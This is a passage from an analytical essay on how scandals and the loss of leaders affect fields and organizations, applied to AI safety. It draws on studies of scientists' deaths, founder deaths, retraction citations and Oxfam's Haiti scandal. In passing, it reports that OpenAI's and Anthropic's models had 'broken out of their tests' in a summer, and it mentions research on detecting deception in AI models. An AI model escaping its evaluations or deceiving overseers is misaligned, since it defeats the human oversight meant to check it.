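Critics also argued that the warnings were organized. On the night of the company chiefs' statements, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole episode was a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules written to suit the companies they govern) or "an election-season psyop."

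Wang (2026) makes the case in more detail in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student-run Stanford Review. Wang claims that people tied to the movement used the July incident, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. Hedley also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee that got most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. Wang also notes that Anthropic was among the largest sources of campaign money for two members of Congress, one from each party, who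 introduced AI bills two days after the July disclosure.

These links are evidence of a small field, but only weak evidence of a plan. If seven in ten groups in a field take money from the same funder, about half of all random pairs will share that funder, whether or not they have ever spoken. Messages, shared drafts or payments made shortly before the events would be much stronger evidence. Some coordination certainly took place, since 1,300 people at rival companies signed the same letter. The two nonprofits' part in it was public, and campaigners on most issues coordinate in this way.

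Coxon fits the theory least well. He lost money by resigning two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and his complaint was about the company that critics saw as the center of the network. He kept shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked that company too. The strongest reason for suspicion is that three rivals endorsed Amodei's essay so quickly. They may have talked privately beforehand, or they may have been responding to a summer in which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of their tests.

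The movement's representatives mostly replied that nobody is in charge. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that some of its ideas are "just strange enough" that people can sincerely misread them, and a nonprofit worker at its New York conference described the movement as based on values rather than identity (eNCA). The reply that nobody is in charge answers the charge that the movement is a cult, but it is a weaker answer to Wang, because a few large funders can shape what many groups work on without giving orders. Shared funding also makes reputational contagion more likely, because an opponent can use it to connect almost any AI safety group to Bankman-Fried in two or three steps.

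### The climate emails of 2009

Climate science went through something similar. In November 2009, weeks before a United Nations summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at Britain's University of East Anglia and posted more than a thousand emails between climate scientists. Opponents presented some of them as proof that the scientists had manipulated data. Later inquiries found no fraud, though one criticized the researchers for a lack of openness.

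Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed Americans about climate change in 2008 and again around the start of 2010. In the second survey, fewer people believed that the world was warming, and fewer trusted climate scientists. The researchers attributed part of the change to the Climategate emails. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist values, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than other sources on the subject.

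Political scientists at the University of Connecticut blamed the recession instead. Concern about the environment had long tended to fall when unemployment rose, and Europeans had also become less worried about the climate. Both explanations may be partly right. The Yale and George Mason team had a baseline from before the leak, which the Politico figure lacks, but the cause of the decline still remained in dispute.

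The emails were the climate scientists' own words and seemed to show misconduct, while the 2026 attacks relied on associations and unpopular opinions, so the climate case was a harsher test of a field's reputation. If the same pattern holds for AI, most of the lost trust will be among people who already supported the attackers, and much of it won't show up in a national average.

### Trust, belief and influence

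Trust in AI safety advocates, belief in the risk they warn about, and their influence over officials can move in different directions. After FTX, many effective altruists lost trust in the movement's leaders but kept its principles. In a 2026 Politico poll, most Americans said AI posed a real danger, while officials were calling the people best known for that warning dystopian. Someone can fear AI and dislike effective altruists without contradiction. The later evidence on guilt by association includes experiments that test how much a messenger's bad reputation affects how people judge the message.

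Officials' decisions do not simply follow either kind of opinion. Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown, regardless of the polls, but members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on AI. Curi and Caputo describe safety as a concern of both parties. An AI safety group that had lost the White House's support could still find members of Congress willing to listen if its staff knew people there and its name did not put Republicans off.

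Amodei had lost favor with the White House before the campaign began. Months before the memo, some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with Trump, and officials advised against it because, one told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The memo therefore can't have caused their opposition to a meeting, although it may have made it harder for anyone in the administration to support one later.

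## Sudden deaths of scientists, founders and heads of state as natural experiments

Few leaders in AI safety have left an organization for reasons unrelated to how it was doing, so the effect of losing them is hard to isolate. Economists who study heads of state have the same problem. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession.

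Sudden deaths are useful natural experiments because their timing rarely depends on a country's recent growth or a company's recent sales. People who die in office still differ from those who survive, most obviously in age, so researchers need a comparison group of similar leaders who lived. Slow deaths are weaker evidence because a sick leader may cut back early or groom a successor. Because a death carries no disgrace, these studies can't measure reputational contagion.

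### Coauthors of star scientists

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, selected for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. They excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death, leaving 112 scientists with 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools.

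Azoulay and colleagues paired almost every coauthor of a star scientist who died with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator was still alive, and compared the two groups before and after the death. They weighted each paper by how often researchers cite the journal that published it. Coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or by about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The gap became clear only after three or four years, and it kept widening. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the decline was delayed because the star's last ideas took time to run out and many coauthors had grants lasting three to five years.

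Losing a working partner explains little of this. On average, coauthors had last published with the star nine years before the death, and those who had worked with the star often or recently did not lose significantly more than the rest. Losing a patron doesn't seem to explain it either. Coauthors fared no worse if the star had sat on grant panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and the stars' former students fared no worse than other coauthors. But coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost roughly 11% on top of the 6% that the others lost.

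The stars' knowledge therefore seems to have mattered more than their connections, although the team could not rule out their influence over journal editors. The stars also mattered to people who no longer worked with them, so an organization that counts only current colleagues as dependent on a researcher would miss much of this loss.

### What outsiders did

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers both a dead scientist's coauthors and the other researchers on the same subject, who write most of the papers. Its sample is 452 eminent life scientists, from a pool of 12,935, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. About 41% of the deaths were sudden and 51% followed a long illness. The main results held for each group separately.

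Deciding which papers belonged to a scientist's subfield was the hard part. One example is Ira Herskowitz, a San Francisco biologist who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. In his final five years he was last author, the position that life scientists give to the head of the laboratory, on 12 papers, and each defined one subfield. One was a 1998 article in Science on how budding yeast forms spores. An algorithm in PubMed, the public database of medical research, found 72 papers related to it by matching keywords, titles and abstracts. The algorithm ignored citations and coauthorship, so a stranger's paper counted as readily as a former student's.

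The team matched each paper with others from the same journal and year that had a similar number of authors and citations and whose last author was a living star of similar age. The paper on yeast had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C. The papers related to each match formed a control subfield. The team compared the 3,076 subfields of the 452 dead scientists with 31,142 control subfields belonging to 5,809 living stars. Before the deaths, publication had followed similar trends in both groups.

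The team excluded the star's own papers and divided the rest into those by collaborators (anyone who had ever published with the star) and those by everyone else. After the death, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers on average, so for every 100 papers, the subfield lost 2.3 from collaborators and gained 7.7 from others, a net gain of about 5%. The team's direct estimate for all authors was a 5.2% gain, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change.

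The 8.6% rise is relative to subfields where the star did not die. Publication in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but other scientists' output declined more slowly where the star had died.

Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and few came from the star's established rivals. The number of papers that ended up among the most cited 1% in medicine rose by about 38%, while the number of rarely cited papers hardly changed. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and many did not cite the star at all. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they had moved effort out of other subjects.

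### What had kept the newcomers out

Few of the stars were in a position to block outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist deterred outsiders. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, and by about 4% after the death of a less cited one.

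The team then split the subfields of the more cited stars at the median on each of six possible barriers to entry. The table shows how much the number of papers by outsiders rose in each half.

| Possible barrier | Rise where barrier was low | Rise where barrier was high |
|---|---|---|
| Papers closely packed around one topic | 22% | 7% |
| Papers mostly citing each other | 17% | 10% |
| Researchers mostly writing with each other | 14% | 7% |
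| Star's collaborators wrote many editorials | 16% | 9% |
| Star's collaborators sat on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Star's collaborators held much of the NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

The editorials stand in for editing a journal, since the team had no full record of editorial boards. All six rows show a gap in the same direction, but many of the gaps are small enough to be chance, and the rows are not independent tests because they describe the same subfields. They are also correlations, because nobody assigned barriers to subfields at random. The row on grant panels is the most striking. Where the star's friends helped decide who got money, outsiders did not arrive at all, though that estimate rests on few subfields.

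In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin concluded that star scientists tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long." In 2019 they declined to draw policy conclusions, partly because control by a few leaders might help a very young field build shared assumptions and methods.

### Founders and chief executives

The losses are much larger in young companies. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 founders. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the data came from tax records on 73,000 Norwegian firms started between 1999 and 2015, and a founder was anyone who owned at least 10% at the start. The main effect was closure among small startups and lower growth among larger ones, and sales at the larger ones fell by about 60% on average.

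An earlier draft, Becker and Hvide (2015), *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, gives more detail on a smaller sample, 205 founders who had owned a majority of the shares. Becker and Hvide matched each firm to one started in the same year by a similar founder who lived. The affected firms' survival rate was 13 percentage points lower one to two years after the death and 14 points lower after three to five years, although the two economists had expected a dip and then a rebound. About 20% of the affected firms went bankrupt before 2010, compared with 10% of the matched firms. Bankruptcy in Norway means that creditors take over, so not all the closures were heirs choosing to shut a family business.

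To test whether the damage came simply from a sudden change at the top, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of founding chief executives with those of hired ones. The founders' deaths did much more damage. In the draft of their paper, the deaths of minority owners had little or no effect, even when they worked at the firm. If that is right, the published average, which includes minority owners, understates the damage from losing a majority founder.

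A founder's death may also hurt lenders. Medeiros (2021) found that Brazilian startups became 7 percentage points more likely to default after a founder died, mainly when the founder was also the manager.

Most hospital patients come back to work, so a chief executive's illness allows a comparison of the same firm with its boss present and absent, without the complication of a successor. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied chief executives' hospital stays using records on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. Profitability and investment both fell during the absence, while hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. Becker and Hvide, summarizing an earlier draft, report that a chief executive spending more than 30 days in hospital within a year lowered operating return on assets (yearly operating profit as a share of everything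 the firm owns) by about one percentage point. The average for Becker and Hvide's own Norwegian firms was about 6%, so a one-point drop is noticeable but far from a collapse.

Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found from stock market reactions that many chief executives reduce their companies' value and that the deaths of old chief executives tend to increase it. The reactions also predicted the companies' later performance, so they were at least partly informed.

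### Heads of state

Leaders can therefore matter a great deal even if their deaths do no harm on average. Suppose ten organizations lose their leaders, and five then grow by 20% while the other five shrink by 20%. The average effect is zero, but all ten depended heavily on who was in charge.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether a country's economic growth changes after its leader dies in office. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. According to Kellogg Insight, 65 of these leaders died in office of natural causes and 12 died in accidents. Growth did change after these deaths. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, puts the standard deviation of leaders' effect on growth at about 1.5 percentage points a year. Replacing a fairly good leader with an average one would lower annual growth by roughly that much. An economy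 that grows by 3% a year is 34% larger after a decade, compared with 16% larger at 1.5% a year.

The effects were strongest in autocracies, where leaders face few constraints. This makes sense, since a prime minister who needs parliament's consent can do less good or harm alone. But few democratic leaders died in office, so a moderate effect in democracies could have gone unnoticed.

### What makes a loss large

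Firm age is the best-documented factor. In Becker and Hvide's draft, the losses were large for firms up to seven years old and smaller for older ones. According to Monash Business School, the published version found a severe and lasting fall in sales even in firms more than eight years old, so dependence on a founder seems to fade slowly. The effect of a founder's death can reverse in mature companies. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study of 53 listed American companies in which share prices tended to fall when a chief executive died but to rise when the chief executive was also the founder.

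The evidence that leaders matter more when they face few constraints comes mainly from heads of state. The evidence from companies is mixed. Bennedsen and colleagues found larger effects in family-controlled firms, where outside shareholders have less say. But Norwegian family startups coped better than others with a founder's death, perhaps because a relative already knew the business. Only about 6% of the startups in the draft were family firms, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

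Skills that nobody else has seem to matter in firms and in science, but these studies did not test them in government. Danish firms suffered most from a chief executive's absence in industries that rely more on skilled people than on equipment. Norwegian founders mattered much more if they worked in the firm than if they had only put up the money. In science, a star's death hurt coauthors most when they worked on the star's own topics. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon reported in a 2010 draft that firm performance fell when chief executives died but not when board members did.

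Many AI safety groups have all three features. Much of the field dates from 2015 or later, its work depends on scarce expertise, and nobody can easily overrule some of its leaders. The last point applies most strongly to individual donors, who face fewer constraints in giving away their own money than most presidents face in office. This suggests that replacing one large donor with another could change the field's direction a great deal, but it is only an analogy, because none of these studies covers the death of a philanthropist.

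### How far the results carry over to AI safety

AI safety is too small a field for a study like these. About 3.5% of the elite life scientists in the 2019 study died while active over 29 years, or roughly one in 830 a year. If AI safety has 50 people of similar importance and they died at the same rate, it would lose one about every 17 years, and probably less often, since many of them are young. Resignations and scandals are far more common. The studies of deaths can still give a rough idea of how much is lost when a person is gone, and whether anyone fills the gap.

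In biomedicine, outsiders filled the gap left by a star scientist's death. That requires plenty of outsiders, and collaborators who write only a small share of the papers. The percentages from the 2019 study imply that if collaborators write more than about 29% of a subfield's papers, their losses outweigh the outsiders' gains. If they write half, a subfield that produces 100 papers would lose about 10 from collaborators and gain about 4 from outsiders. AI safety had roughly 600 technical researchers in 2025, divided among several subjects, and the elite life scientists alone outnumber them by more than 20 to one. A leading researcher's past coauthors could easily write more than 29% of the papers on a narrow topic like detecting deception in AI models, though nobody seems to have counted.

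Funding is another difference. American life scientists also rely on one main funder, but the NIH keeps running grant competitions when a leading scientist dies, and panels of other scientists judge the applications. After a star's death, the number of NIH awards behind collaborators' papers fell by about 23%, while the number behind other people's papers rose by about 12%. An AI safety philanthropy might instead drop a subject once the person it trusted to lead the work is gone, leaving newcomers nothing to apply for. If it keeps funding the subject, it may ask the dead researcher's friends whom to fund. The closest parallel is the row on grant panels, where outsiders stayed away.

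After a leading AI safety researcher dies, the most likely newcomers are researchers at AI companies, who know the newest methods and have the best access to advanced models. They might bring fresh ideas to the field's main questions, as outsiders did in biomedicine. But biomedical newcomers moved between subjects within academic research, while a company decides what its staff work on. Companies have good reason to fund work that makes models more reliable or harder to misuse, but less reason to fund research that might show a product shouldn't be released. The number of papers could therefore rise after a death, as it did in biology, even as work stopped on the questions the dead researcher cared about. The success of outsiders in biology is therefore only weak reassurance for AI safety.

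Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to other kinds of research. They expected insiders to take over where work needs expensive shared equipment, as in particle physics, and succession to be easier where people work alone or in very small teams. AI safety includes both kinds of work. Testing unreleased models needs a company's permission and a great deal of computing power, so the company will probably choose who continues it. Theoretical work needs little more than time and a salary, and anyone able to understand it could take it up. Azoulay and colleagues found effects of similar size in subfields that depend on clinical trials, the part of medicine closest to heavy-equipment research, but there were too few of these subfields to settle the matter.

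The Norwegian startups resemble a young nonprofit more closely than a biology laboratory does. A 60% fall in income would cost Lantern, the imaginary testing group with a $3 million budget, $1.8 million a year. The actual loss might be larger, or it might be nothing, because $2.4 million of Lantern's income comes through its founder's relationship with one foundation. A startup's customers leave one at a time, while a single foundation director could withdraw that money or just as well promise to keep paying while the board looks for a successor.

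## Citation studies of scientific misconduct

A retraction tends to damage a scientist's reputation without taking the scientist away from colleagues, so it is a better test of reputational contagion than a death, which usually leaves the reputation intact. A retraction is a journal's notice that an article it published no longer counts as part of the scientific record, while a correction amends an article and leaves it standing. Editors, authors or the authors' employer can start a retraction. Journals retract only about one article in 10,000, although the rate has been rising.

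The economist Pierre Azoulay, who worked on the studies of star scientists' deaths, has also studied retractions with two other teams. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) classified 1,104 retractions of biomedical articles. About a third involved fake data and a quarter came from mistakes. The rest included plagiarism, duplicate publication and results that nobody could reproduce. Some retraction notices explain the problem in detail, while others are a single sentence that doesn't make clear whether anyone cheated.

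### How citations measure contagion

Scientists cite the work they build on, so citations are a rough record of whose findings they trust. Most citation studies of misconduct count citations to papers that a scientist published before a retraction. The content of those papers cannot change, so if they start to attract fewer citations than similar papers by others, readers' opinions have probably changed. Citation counts don't measure lost jobs, grants or invitations, and some authors leave out citations for tactical reasons.

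Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, followed 45,039 earlier papers by 1,737 authors who each had one retraction. They compared each with papers from the same field and year that had a similar citation record up to the retraction. When the authors had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers later received 6.9% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers. The gap was 4.7% in the first two years and 12.5% after five years or more.

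Each of an author's sound earlier papers lost an average of 0.091 citations a year. If that was a 6.9% loss, each paper would otherwise have had about 1.3 citations a year. The average author had about 26 such papers, which together lost about 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the retracted paper itself, which lost about 2.9. After five years, the yearly loss on the earlier papers had grown to 5.4 citations.

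### Fraud and honest error

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues measured how a retraction affects citations to other researchers' papers on the same subject. They found these papers with PubMed's matching algorithm, excluded any that shared an author with the retracted article, and compared the rest with papers printed next to them in the same journal issues. After a retraction, the related papers received 5.7% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers.

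The effect on neighboring papers depended heavily on the reason for the retraction. They lost no citations when the findings remained intact, as in most cases of plagiarism. When the findings were clearly invalid, neighboring papers lost 7.8% of their citations after deliberate deception and none, on average, after an honest mistake.

One explanation is that readers learned the whole subject may be less promising than it looked, since one laboratory had to fake its results. The other is stigma, meaning that scientists avoid a subject so that colleagues won't think less of them. To separate the two, the economists compared citations from companies with citations from universities, assuming that company scientists care more about a working product than about academic standing. Both groups abandoned the retracted papers to the same extent, but university scientists also cited the neighboring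 papers about 5% less, while company scientists hardly changed. The difference appeared only in papers that no patent had ever cited, but these were more than 90% of the sample. Stigma therefore seems to explain at least part of the decline in citations.

In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) found that scientists lost more citations after misconduct than after mistakes. They studied 376 faculty members at American medical schools who had at least one retraction. To measure damage to the scientist rather than the topic, they excluded earlier papers on the same subject as the retracted one. Citations to the remaining earlier papers fell by 10.7% on average. The drop was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after a mistake, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

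Lu and colleagues found no loss for authors who had reported the error themselves, although the retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations either way. This may mean that scientists reward honesty, or that the errors people report are the easiest to forgive.

### Famous and junior authors

*The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) examines who in a team gets the blame when a joint paper is retracted. The title refers to the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect," the tendency of famous scientists to receive most of the credit for joint work. The sample was 276 retracted team papers with 732 authors. It left out self-reported errors and authors with several retractions, so outsiders usually had little idea who was at fault.

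Authors of average standing lost 10.8% of citations to their earlier work, while authors in the top tenth lost little or nothing. Average authors lost the most when they had an eminent coauthor and much less when their coauthors had no earlier papers, perhaps because readers could then suspect someone even less established.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger compared scientists from different retracted papers and found nearly the opposite for fraud. The table shows how far citations to earlier work fell.

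| Scientist's standing before the retraction | After a mistake | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Other three quarters | 9.2% | 9.5% |

The figure for famous scientists after misconduct is the largest of the four, but the evidence for this difference is weak. When the team ranked scientists by grant money instead of citations, the losses after misconduct were closer together, at about 18% for the top quarter and 14% for the rest.

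Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, can reconcile the two studies. Suppose readers think a scientist is reliable with probability p, and unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones (α > 1). After a retraction, readers' estimate falls from p to p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × α).

Suppose readers start with 95% confidence in a famous scientist and 50% in an unknown one. If α is 2, which might suit an ordinary mistake, confidence in the famous scientist falls 5 points to 90%, and confidence in the unknown one falls 17 points to 33%. If α is 25, which might suit proven fraud, the famous scientist loses 52 points, falling to 43%, and the unknown one loses 46, falling to 4%. A strong reputation therefore reduces the loss when the evidence is weak but increases it when the evidence is strong.

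Misconduct made up almost the same share of retractions for the most cited quarter of scientists (38%) as for the others (42%). That does not fit this account, because if famous scientists were more reliable, misconduct should make up a smaller share of their retractions. Readers may be punishing famous frauds more because the press covers them more.

Both samples probably understate the harm to beginners, because Jin and colleagues could measure losses only for people with earlier papers and the medical school study left out trainees. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on scientific careers* (2023) found that retracted authors with less than ten years of publishing experience were left with less senior and less productive coauthors.

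### Close collaborators and the wider field

*Guilt by association* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019) examines collaborators who had no part in the misconduct, whereas Jin's study examined coauthors of the bad paper itself. It starts from 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded medical research, found a scientist guilty. It then compares 856 people who had written other papers with one of these scientists in the previous five years with 1,149 collaborators of scientists who had held similar grants.

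After the misconduct finding, the former collaborators' new papers received 8–9% fewer citations than the comparison group's, excluding papers written with the guilty scientist. The collaborators published about as many papers as before, so they do not seem to have worked less. The least cited quarter of collaborators received 34% fewer citations, while the most cited quarter had no significant loss.

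One weakness is that the gap opened in the year before the Office published its findings, so the two groups may already have been diverging. Hussinger and Pellens suggest that rumors spread during the investigations, and the groups had looked alike two and three years before publication. In a 2017 Retraction Watch interview, *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?*, they said their results were causal if one accepted the assumptions of their models.

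The Office names the guilty person and describes what they did, so readers could have known that these collaborators were innocent, but publishing the facts did not fully protect them.

| Work affected | Average fall in citations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The retracted paper | 69% | Azoulay, Furman and colleagues |
| The author's earlier papers on other subjects | 10.7% | Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger |
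| New papers by uninvolved former collaborators | 8–9% | Hussinger and Pellens |
| Strangers' papers on the same subject | 5.7% | Azoulay, Furman and colleagues |

The samples differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. But citation losses among strangers in the same subject were more than half as large as those among former collaborators. Cutting ties with a disgraced colleague would therefore not protect a scientist who kept working on the same questions.

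Within a subject, papers that had cited the retracted article lost 14.8% of their citations, while papers that the retracted article had itself cited gained about 6%, presumably because researchers returned to sounder earlier work. Only papers from the three years before the retraction lost citations. Fast-growing subjects lost 14.4%, compared with 3.4% in other subjects.

Each related paper lost about 0.17 citations a year. The average subject had about 60 related papers, so it lost roughly ten citations a year in total. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues put the loss per subject at 75 citations over the years they could follow, equivalent to losing one highly cited paper.

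The effect on new work was larger. Where the retracted findings were clearly invalid, the number of new papers on the subject fell by about 27% relative to similar subjects. NIH funding fell by about 74%, but this probably exaggerates the cut. The team counted only grants that led to a paper on the subject within three years, so a drop in papers would look like a drop in funding even if the NIH had changed nothing.

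The Woo-Suk Hwang case shows how an overreaction to misconduct can waste good ideas. In 2005, Hwang's team in South Korea claimed in Science to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and the journal retracted the article within a year. The South Korean government reduced its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists elsewhere left the field. In late 2007, Harvard researchers showed that some of the team's lesser claims pointed to a useful method.

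*The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* reports on 210 American scientists who faced public allegations of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. Citations to their earlier work fell, and fell most among their closest coauthors, especially men. Such allegations have no bearing on whether a finding is true, so it is hard to explain the drop as readers learning something new about the research. Close coauthors may have known more about the behavior, or had more reason to publicly distance themselves from it.

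### Colleagues auditing shared work

Citation counts also don't measure the time innocent colleagues spend checking which work they can still trust. Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, admitted to falsifying data throughout his career. Many of the doctoral dissertations he had supervised relied on his fraudulent data and needed reassessment. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* quotes the investigating committee's concern for his former students and postdoctoral researchers, whose publications "were suddenly becoming worthless."

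Behavioral science faced a similar problem when Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, was accused of data fraud. Gino denied it, but Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Some of her colleagues set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to check the shared work themselves. It invited all 143 of her coauthors to say where the data in their joint papers had come from.

Many Co-Authors asked about each study in a paper separately. It asked whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data and, if the answer was yes or "don't know," whether the coauthor had ever seen the raw data and whether they still had what they would need to reproduce the result. A coauthor could therefore clear some studies in a paper and leave others in doubt, a distinction that is lost when the whole paper is retracted.

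The site posted the answers without checking them, so they are testimony rather than proof. Juliana Schroeder, a professor at Berkeley, went further by seeking the raw data for every experiment in her joint papers with Gino and trying to rerun the analyses. Seadle reports in *The Many Co-Authors Project* that the two had worked together on seven articles and 26 conference presentations. Such an audit takes months of work, and it may not clear someone whose coauthor kept the only copy of the data.

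Nobody seems to have tested whether an audit restores the trust that coauthors lose. The result for self-reported errors suggests it might help, but those authors were admitting their own mistakes, not defending work they had shared with someone under suspicion.

### Research without a retraction system

Much AI safety research appears as preprints (papers posted without peer review), blog posts and company reports. Their authors can withdraw or amend them, but usually no editor can force them to, and no index records the reason. The citation studies all start from a dated, public finding of misconduct, so they can't show what happens in a field that often lacks such findings.

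Bad results would probably last longer without retractions. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, while a failed replication has little or no effect. Even so, *Continued use of retracted papers* found that authors often cite retracted work without showing any awareness of the retraction. An unsound safety test that someone refutes in a blog post could therefore remain in use for years.

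The effect on innocent colleagues is less clear. An obscure error may never attract enough attention to hurt them. In a public scandal, they would lack an official statement of which papers were affected and whether anyone had cheated. In biomedicine, the distinction between honest error and misconduct made a large difference to neighboring papers. In Science 2.0's *Should scientists handle retractions differently?*, Azoulay argued that journals should state the reasons for a retraction. In AI safety, employers, funders or online commenters would have to do this, and some of them would have a stake in the explanation.

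Other features of the field suggest larger losses than the biomedical average. It has grown quickly and most of its papers are recent, and in biomedicine both were associated with larger losses. It is also small, so many researchers would have worked with anyone prominent. Company reports often list junior staff beside well-known leaders, and Jin and colleagues found that ordinary authors lost the most in that arrangement.

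A researcher's career could survive losing a tenth of their citations. How funders react matters more, since Coefficient Giving could stop funding a subject in a single decision. The Hwang case is a closer guide to funders' reactions than the averages.

Company researchers would also find it hard to do what Schroeder did, because they lose access to the data when they leave. If a colleague on a company report turned out to have faked data, the company would decide whether outsiders could learn which parts were sound.

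## Donation and survival records after scandals in charities and churches

An organization's survival after a scandal usually depends on whether people keep funding it, which charities' accounts and tax filings record. *Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on ethical violations, apologies, trust and donations. Many studies in this area ask people how they would react to an invented scandal. Records of what donors and churchgoers did after real scandals are better evidence of how much an organization stands to lose.

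### Fraud and closure

Archambeault and Webber (2018), in *Fraud survival in nonprofit organizations*, studied 115 nonprofits where a fraud had become public. They searched filings, news stories and social media for signs that each was still operating, and found that more than a quarter had closed for good within three years. Their article in The Conversation, *Fraud can scuttle nonprofits but the bigger and older ones fare better*, puts the overall closure rate for nonprofits at 4 to 16% over the same period, 2000 to 2012.

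At that rate, between 5 and 18 of the 115 would have closed anyway, compared with the 29 or so that did close. Fraud may therefore have caused between 11 and 24 of the closures. The true number is probably nearer the lower end, because small and young nonprofits close more often even without fraud, and a charity with accounting loose enough to hide a theft may already have been failing. The sample is also small, so the observed closure rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 33%.

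Theft can also close a small charity by draining its money, even if every donor stays loyal. After a director embezzled more than $50,000, the Fairmont-Marion County Food Pantry in West Virginia shut for two months in 2009, leaving 1,200 people without its help.

Older and larger organizations were more likely to survive. The United Way in Washington, D.C., which was raising more than $90 million a year, cut some services but kept operating after its former head stole almost $500,000. Older and larger charities also tend to have stricter governance policies, so good management may partly explain why they survive more often.

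In one study, nonprofits were less likely to survive a fraud when an executive had committed it, or when the organization had defrauded the public rather than being defrauded by its own staff. A dishonest leader can take more money than a junior employee, and the charity then loses its leader, money and reputation at once. The study can't show which of those losses did the most harm.

### Oxfam after Haiti

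Oxfam GB, Britain's largest aid charity, is a much larger case and is documented in detail. In 2011 it investigated its staff in Haiti, where it had run a large relief operation after the 2010 earthquake, and found misconduct that included the use of prostitutes on its property. Three people resigned, including the country director, and Oxfam dismissed four others. It issued a press release and informed its regulator, but did not report that aid recipients, possibly including minors, might have been involved. Clarke notes in *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* that neither the regulator nor the government department that funded Oxfam asked for more detail, and the matter went no further for six years.

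On February 9, 2018, The Times alleged on its front page that Oxfam had covered up sexual misconduct by its staff in Haiti. Part of the misconduct had been public since 2011, so most of the damage must have come from the new details, the charge of concealment and the timing. Britain was then investigating historic child sexual abuse, which made the allegations resonate more.

About 7,000 regular givers canceled their donations to Oxfam right after its Haiti scandal. *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (Civil Society, 2018) reports that by July the charity had lost as many regular givers as it would normally lose in a year. Its fundraising director admitted that in March the charity had "wrongly assumed" that everyone who was going to react had already done so.

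The table shows Oxfam's income in the financial year that ended seven weeks after the story broke and in the following year. The figures come from Oxfam's *Annual Report & Accounts 2018/19* (2019), a later press statement by Oxfam, and, for regular giving, Civil Society's *Legacy boost sees Oxfam income increase despite ‘our most difficult year’*.

| Source of income (£ million) | 2017/18 | 2018/19 | Change |
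|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, UN agencies and other institutions | 209.3 | 185.9 | −23.4 |
| Shops and other trading | 93.9 | 92.8 | −1.1 |
| Regular giving | 52.2 | 47.0 | −5.2 |
| Legacies | 18.0 | 54.4 | +36.4 |
| Everything else | 53.8 | 54.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | 427.2 | 434.1 | +6.9 |

The rise in total income came entirely from legacies, which are gifts in wills. People usually write their wills years before they die, so a record year for legacies does not show that donors trusted the organization in 2018 or that the scandal did no harm. If legacies had stayed at £18 million, total income would have fallen by about 7%.

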